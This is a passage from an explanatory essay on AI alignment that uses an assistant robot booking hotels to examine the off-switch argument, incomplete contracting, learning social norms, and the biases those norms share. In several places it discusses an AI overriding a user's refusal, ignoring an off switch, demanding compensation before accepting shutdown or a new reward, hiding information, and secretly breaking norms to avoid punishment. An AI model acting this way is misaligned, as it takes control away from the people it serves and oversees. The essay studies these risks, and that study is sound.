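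Alice might care more about having the last word when more is at stake. If this preference grew quickly enough with the stakes, or took priority over all her others, Rob would always defer to her. He would then obey even refusals that she would deeply regret, and he would defer only because of this preference, not because he was uncertain about her others.

It is also uncertain whether the idealized Alice would want this. She knows how often the tired Alice turns down good hotels, so she might advise the tired Alice to let Rob decide, just as Lonnie-Plus advises against the milk. Or she might advise her to keep the switch because machines can be faulty. The second piece of advice is sensible, but Rob has no access to the idealized Alice and acts on his own estimate of what she would say. A fault like the sign error in Carey's example could corrupt that estimate along with everything else,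 and Rob would then ignore the switch in the situation she wanted it for.

Designers could avoid this by giving the two Alices different roles. Rob would use his picture of the idealized Alice to decide what to propose and what to explain, and he would have to accept the actual Alice's answer even when he thought it mistaken. She would keep control and still benefit from his better proposals. But realizing her preferences would no longer be Rob's only objective, and his deference would no longer follow from that objective and his uncertainty about her preferences.

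## Treating assistance as an incomplete contract

People who hire a human assistant rarely write down that the assistant must accept a refusal. She knows it anyway, because she knows what people expect of assistants. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the off-switch researchers, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argue that machines will need this kind of knowledge too. They did not write about biased people, but their argument suggests another reply to the objection. Rob could draw on the norms of the society around Alice, so he would not have to learn everything from her.

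### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A complete contingent contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but hardly anyone can write one in practice. Even a simple agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

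Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a machine's reward function to such a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets without finishing the race. The reward suited the situations its designers had thought about, but not this one. Most of the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in the design of rewards:

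| Why a contract is incomplete | Why a reward function is wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything that might happen | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| Nobody can describe some fact clearly, or prove it to a court | No known technique can teach the machine that goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
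| The parties leave disputes to a third party who will know more | Designers leave some questions to a third party |
| One party keeps information back to gain an advantage | Designers hide information from the machine so that it learns better, or the machine hides information to keep its current reward |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore plan for rewards they know to be incomplete, as the parties to a contract plan for terms they know to be incomplete.

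### The vase

The main example comes from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for every box it moves across a room. It learns the task in an empty room, but when people put it to work, a vase of water is in its path. Nothing in its reward function concerns vases, so it knocks the vase over.

A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say her contract contains an implied term against breaking things. Implied terms also protect her, for example by excusing her from finishing the job if her employer locks her out.

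A rule against breaking vases would not give the robot the worker's ability to predict what her community would condemn. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, she may be right to knock the vase over. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, she may be wrong again. When she cannot tell, she can ask a lawyer or a court.

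Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to make the same predictions and to count a likely condemnation as a loss, much as people do when they feel guilt. They think that programming a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the machine must be able to read norms as it encounters them. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need this, but they do not build such a machine.

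### Who decides when the contract does not

Economists call the authority to make decisions that a contract leaves open a control right. An off switch gives a person a control right over a machine. But under the economic theory, the principal should not always have control. Ownership should go to whichever party's decisions outside the contract affect their joint profit more, and sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the firm to the agent. For a machine, the equivalent is to give it the true human utility function. By this reasoning, if Rob knew what Alice wanted, he should take over her bookings, which is what the objection predicts he will do.

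The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Alice's switch gives her formal authority, but she can't use it well if Rob keeps her ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the off-switch game could also represent a machine's incentive to give people the information they need to use the switch. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent puts less effort into learning about its task if the principal knows enough to overrule it, so a principal may gain by staying uninformed.

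Renegotiation lets the parties change their terms when they know more, but a human agent may demand payment for giving up the old terms. A capable machine with a fixed reward function might also need compensation to accept a new one. The compensation for shutting down that Carey describes is an example. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think uncertainty about the reward may help, since it gives the machine a reason to value correction. They therefore intend to supplement the off-switch argument rather than replace it.

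They also suggest that a machine's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of how well aligned it is, because a badly aligned machine has more to lose from being corrected. But counting its questions would not be enough, because a machine could ask about matters on which it already agreed with people and act alone on the rest.

Finally, the parties can leave a gap for someone else to fill. A court that settles a dispute knows what happened, which the parties could not know when they signed. Custom fills many smaller gaps without any court.

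### A reply to the objection from bias

A defender of Russell's programme could use these ideas to argue as follows:

1. No specification drawn from one person covers every situation, whether she writes it down or a machine infers it from her behaviour.
2. Human agents deal with the gaps by drawing on norms and institutions outside the agreement.
3. Any robustly aligned machine will have to draw on them too.
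4. Norms and institutions reflect the judgement of many people, so they can correct errors peculiar to one person.
5. A machine that draws on them can therefore serve a biased person without having to identify her biases from her behaviour alone.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield defend the first premise only for rewards that designers write. They assert the second and conjecture the third. The fourth premise, the conclusion, and the extension of the first premise to inferred preferences are a reconstruction.

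They list "bounded rationality" among the causes of incomplete contracts, but it does not cover a biased person who gives a clear instruction. In that list, the term means that people fail to foresee some circumstances. Their introduction uses it more broadly, for people who cannot work out the best action in every situation. Both uses explain why an agreement has gaps. Alice leaves no such gap when Rob proposes a particular hotel at a particular price and she refuses it. Her instruction may be a bad one, but it is clear, whereas the worker has no instruction about the vase.

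The example of the peas gives the defender a partial answer. That agreement was clear too, yet few people would insist that the buyer pay for rotten peas, because they interpret the agreement in light of its purpose. Rob could likewise interpret Alice's refusal in light of her wish to be rested for her talk. But while nearly everyone agrees about what a buyer wants from peas, sensible people disagree about how much to spend on a good night's sleep, and Alice may really care more about the money.

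### An implied duty to accept a refusal

The comparison with contracts is more helpful for protecting Alice's veto. A human assistant who thought Alice was too careful with money would still be wrong to book a hotel she had refused. Researchers could check whether people accept this norm by describing the case to them, without finding out how much Alice valued any hotel.

Suppose Rob follows Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal and subtracts a penalty from the value of any booking that the community would condemn. He knows that Alice approves only hotels worth more than 50 to her. He defers if the penalty exceeds the value lost by obeying her, which was 4.5 or 12 in the earlier examples, depending on his beliefs. Alice's wish to have the last word had to outweigh the same loss, but the norm protects her without Rob having to discover such a wish, even if she has never thought about the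 question.

A norm of this kind also distinguishes the adult from the toddler in the driverless car. People generally let adults refuse things that would be good for them, but they don't let small children decide when to stop a car. Rob would not have to draw this distinction by estimating how biased each passenger is.

This restores deference but not the full benefit, because Alice still misses many good hotels. A penalty also has the same problem as a wish for the last word. If it is fixed, Rob still overrides her veto when he thinks enough is at stake, and if it is unlimited, he obeys every refusal.

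People may also disagree about what the norm requires. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI system should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching its user's preferences. They think such an assistant would help people make informed choices and would not claim to know the best answer when the options are hard to compare. But they also say a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. If Alice values her health but refuses a quiet room, helping her make an informed choice supports obeying her, while giving priority to her values might support booking the room anyway.

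Their proposal is closer to current practice than it may sound. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of how helpful or harmless an answer is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that raters are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves.

### What happens to the deference theorem

Theorem 1 shows that a machine uncertain about a rational person's preferences does best to let her decide. If Rob defers to avoid the community's condemnation, he has a different reason. He could know exactly what the hotel was worth to Alice and still think it wrong to book without her consent. The theorem therefore doesn't support this kind of deference, but he could still defer for this reason where the theorem fails.

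Learning about norms may even weaken the original reason to defer. If Rob learns that travellers in Alice's position usually like such hotels, he becomes more confident that she would too. A smaller chance of a misleading answer is then enough for him to book without asking, unless a penalty deters him.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves call learning norms "a distinct research program" from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a lasting pattern that emerges when many people interact. They argue that norms cannot be reduced to preferences and that some preferences result from norms. For example, Alice might refuse expensive hotels because her colleagues would disapprove. Her refusal would then be neither a bias nor simply a matter of taste, and Rob could not understand it by studying her alone.

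A defender could try to restate the theorem using the community's standard. Let U be the action's value by that standard, and let a panel of community members answer Rob in Alice's place. The original proof still works if the panel approves the action exactly when U is zero or more. But this only replaces the assumption that Alice is rational with the assumption that the panel is. Asking a panel would also take time.

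Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose something similar to these panels in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "Model Specification Institutions" would bring together juries, citizens' assemblies or experts, chosen through democratic procedures rather than by AI companies, to write standards and supply examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. A machine facing an unclear case could refer it to a jury or get a prediction of the jury's answer.

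The essay also sketches a mathematical model in which the machine begins uncertain about which actions the community condemns and how people respond to violations, then updates its beliefs as it receives feedback. This resembles an assistance game in which the community's norms take the place of Alice's preferences. A machine is "normatively competent" if it does nearly as well as one that already knew the norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that some violations are unavoidable if a machine can learn a rule only by breaking it.

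They do not prove that a competent machine will defer to anyone, and they warn that it could avoid punishment by breaking norms without people noticing. They therefore add a second measure, which counts the machine's violations whether or not anyone would punish them. If a competent Rob expected no complaint, he might book the hotel secretly, which would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

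### Telling a norm from a habit

Other people's reactions can give Rob information that Alice's behaviour doesn't contain. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of the arrows.

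A machine that assumed the men wanted only to hunt well might dismiss much of this as error. But the others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village. Their reaction is evidence that the practices are rules, which the machine could not have learned by studying how well the arrows fly.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call such rules "silly", meaning that following one brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though the rules may still matter to the people who follow them. They suggest that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones, and they tested this with simulated groups of 100 members. Some members always punished violations and the others never did. Under an important rule, the possible victim of a violation gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost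 1 if not. Under a silly rule, she gained and lost nothing but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Members left if they no longer expected to benefit from staying.

When the researchers gave the members unfounded doubts about how many punishers there were, groups with many silly rules that took little effort to maintain kept more of their members. When there really were too few punishers, those groups collapsed sooner, so their members wasted less time in them. But groups with many silly rules that took a lot of effort to maintain collapsed quickly. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to simulated agents that learn through reinforcement.

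Machines do not yet reliably separate rules from habits. In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model joined two others to answer difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as using a certain symbol. Otherwise, they replied "No response." The 48 rules were arbitrary so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

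A newcomer that only remembered the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a separate component that edited its messages to fit the group's conduct helped considerably. The researchers then gave the other models personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these too, and versions that followed the rule better also tended to copy more of the habits. Finally, they limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. The best-performing model's accuracy and its rate of following the rule both fell by more than half, when the newcomer should have dropped the habits and kept the rule.

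This resembles Rob's difficulty in separating Alice's preferences from her biases. In both cases, a machine has to infer which parts of an observed pattern matter. The experiment used made-up rules and a very uninformative punishment, so machines may do better with familiar norms that people explain. But the experiment gives no reason to assume that replacing preferences with norms makes learning easier.

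*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the contract idea to language models. It treats a model's training reward as an incomplete contract, and gives the example of a model that writes long answers because they score well, even if they don't help the user. A model that doesn't account for local norms might suggest an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. The paper recommends drawing on social norms, on economic methods for balancing people's interests, and on rules such as regulations and written principles. It is a position paper and deliberately leaves the technical details to later work.

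Written principles have gaps of their own. In the constitution it wrote for its models, Anthropic acknowledges that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", a line quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that a fixed document is not enough and that machines must follow norms as they change. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that norms and laws also contain gaps and conflicts. Societies have courts partly for this reason, but their decisions are not always predictable.

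### When the community shares the bias

The fourth premise of the reply holds only for errors that differ from person to person, because pooling many people's judgements removes individual errors but leaves shared ones. Suppose a panel knows Alice well enough to judge which hotels she should take, but its members are also too reluctant to pay high prices. Of the 50 points in Alice's threshold, 20 come from this shared reluctance and 30 are her own. The panel would approve any hotel worth more than 20 to her, and following its advice would be worth 16 to her, compared with 5.5 for obeying her and 10 for booking without asking. If everyone shared all 50 points, following the panel would be worth 5.5, no more than obeying her.

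Communities can be wrong about serious moral questions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites slavery, which societies once accepted and later rejected. A machine that had learned to follow the norms of a slaveholding society would have helped to maintain them. This danger is hard to avoid if machines read a community's system of norms "whatever its content", as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that oppressive norms can shape what their victims want, so the victims' own preferences may not reveal the harm. Enforcement doesn't show that a rule is good either. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that group punishment can sustain almost any arbitrary rule.

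One answer is that other people may judge Alice's choice better than she does, even if they have the same weaknesses. The members of the panel are not tired and are not paying for the room tonight, so present bias should affect them less. Adam Smith described a similar standard in the eighteenth century. He thought a moral person imagines how a fair and well-informed observer, the "impartial spectator", would judge her conduct, and tries to avoid deserving blame even if nobody would blame her. This standard could condemn a norm that everyone follows. But a machine can observe only what people actually blame. To predict what the impartial spectator would blame, it has to idealize the community, which raises the same difficulties as idealizing Alice.

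*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a more practical method. When a rule doesn't fit a situation, a machine could consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people affected. It could work out, for example, that a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles no longer matters once the emergency is over. This is a promising way to fill gaps and set aside outdated rules. It is less useful against a shared bias, because the machine has to learn the simulated negotiators' preferences from the same biased people.

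Courts and renegotiation can correct shared errors if someone objects. Courts normally act when someone brings a dispute, and contracts are renegotiated when at least one party is dissatisfied. If Alice, her friends and the judge all think the hotel is too expensive, nobody will complain that she stayed in the motel. Even when people do complain, change may be slow. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

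Edelman and colleagues hope machines could speed this up by representing the reasons behind people's values. A list of preferences records only that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, so the change looks arbitrary. A machine that also represented people's commitment to universal dignity could recognize the change as progress, and perhaps notice when other norms conflict with that commitment. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models remain mostly theoretical. The method would also work only if the community already held a principle that condemned its error.

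### Whose norms count

Enslaved people did not need to be persuaded that slavery was wrong, but the institutions of the time gave their judgement little or no weight. Since not everyone shared the error, a defender can say that the remedy for a biased community is to include more people in setting its standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes this approach and recommends standards that all relevant stakeholders negotiate and accept.

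Someone still has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) contrasts giving the decision to the people an AI system affects with giving it to experts on ethical questions. Experts might notice an error that most people share, but choosing the experts requires a view about whose judgement is sound. A vote treats people more equally but can preserve the majority's bias. Either choice is a normative assumption, but one that people can see, argue about and change, unlike a designer's private assumption.

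People also belong to several communities at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a machine that chooses suppliers for a shop and receives a salesperson's emails insulting a racial group. One community might want the machine to reject the supplier, another might think that free speech makes the remarks irrelevant to business, and a third might reject anyone who makes personal attacks. Alice's hotel raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Her employer's travel policy may favour cheap rooms, her doctor may tell her to sleep more, and her family may admire thrift.

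In many societies, people would say that how Alice spends her own money is her business. The essay allows for this, since it counts a community's decision to leave a matter to individuals as one of the community's norms. Rob would then have good reason to accept her refusal, but he couldn't tell from the norm whether she had made a mistake.
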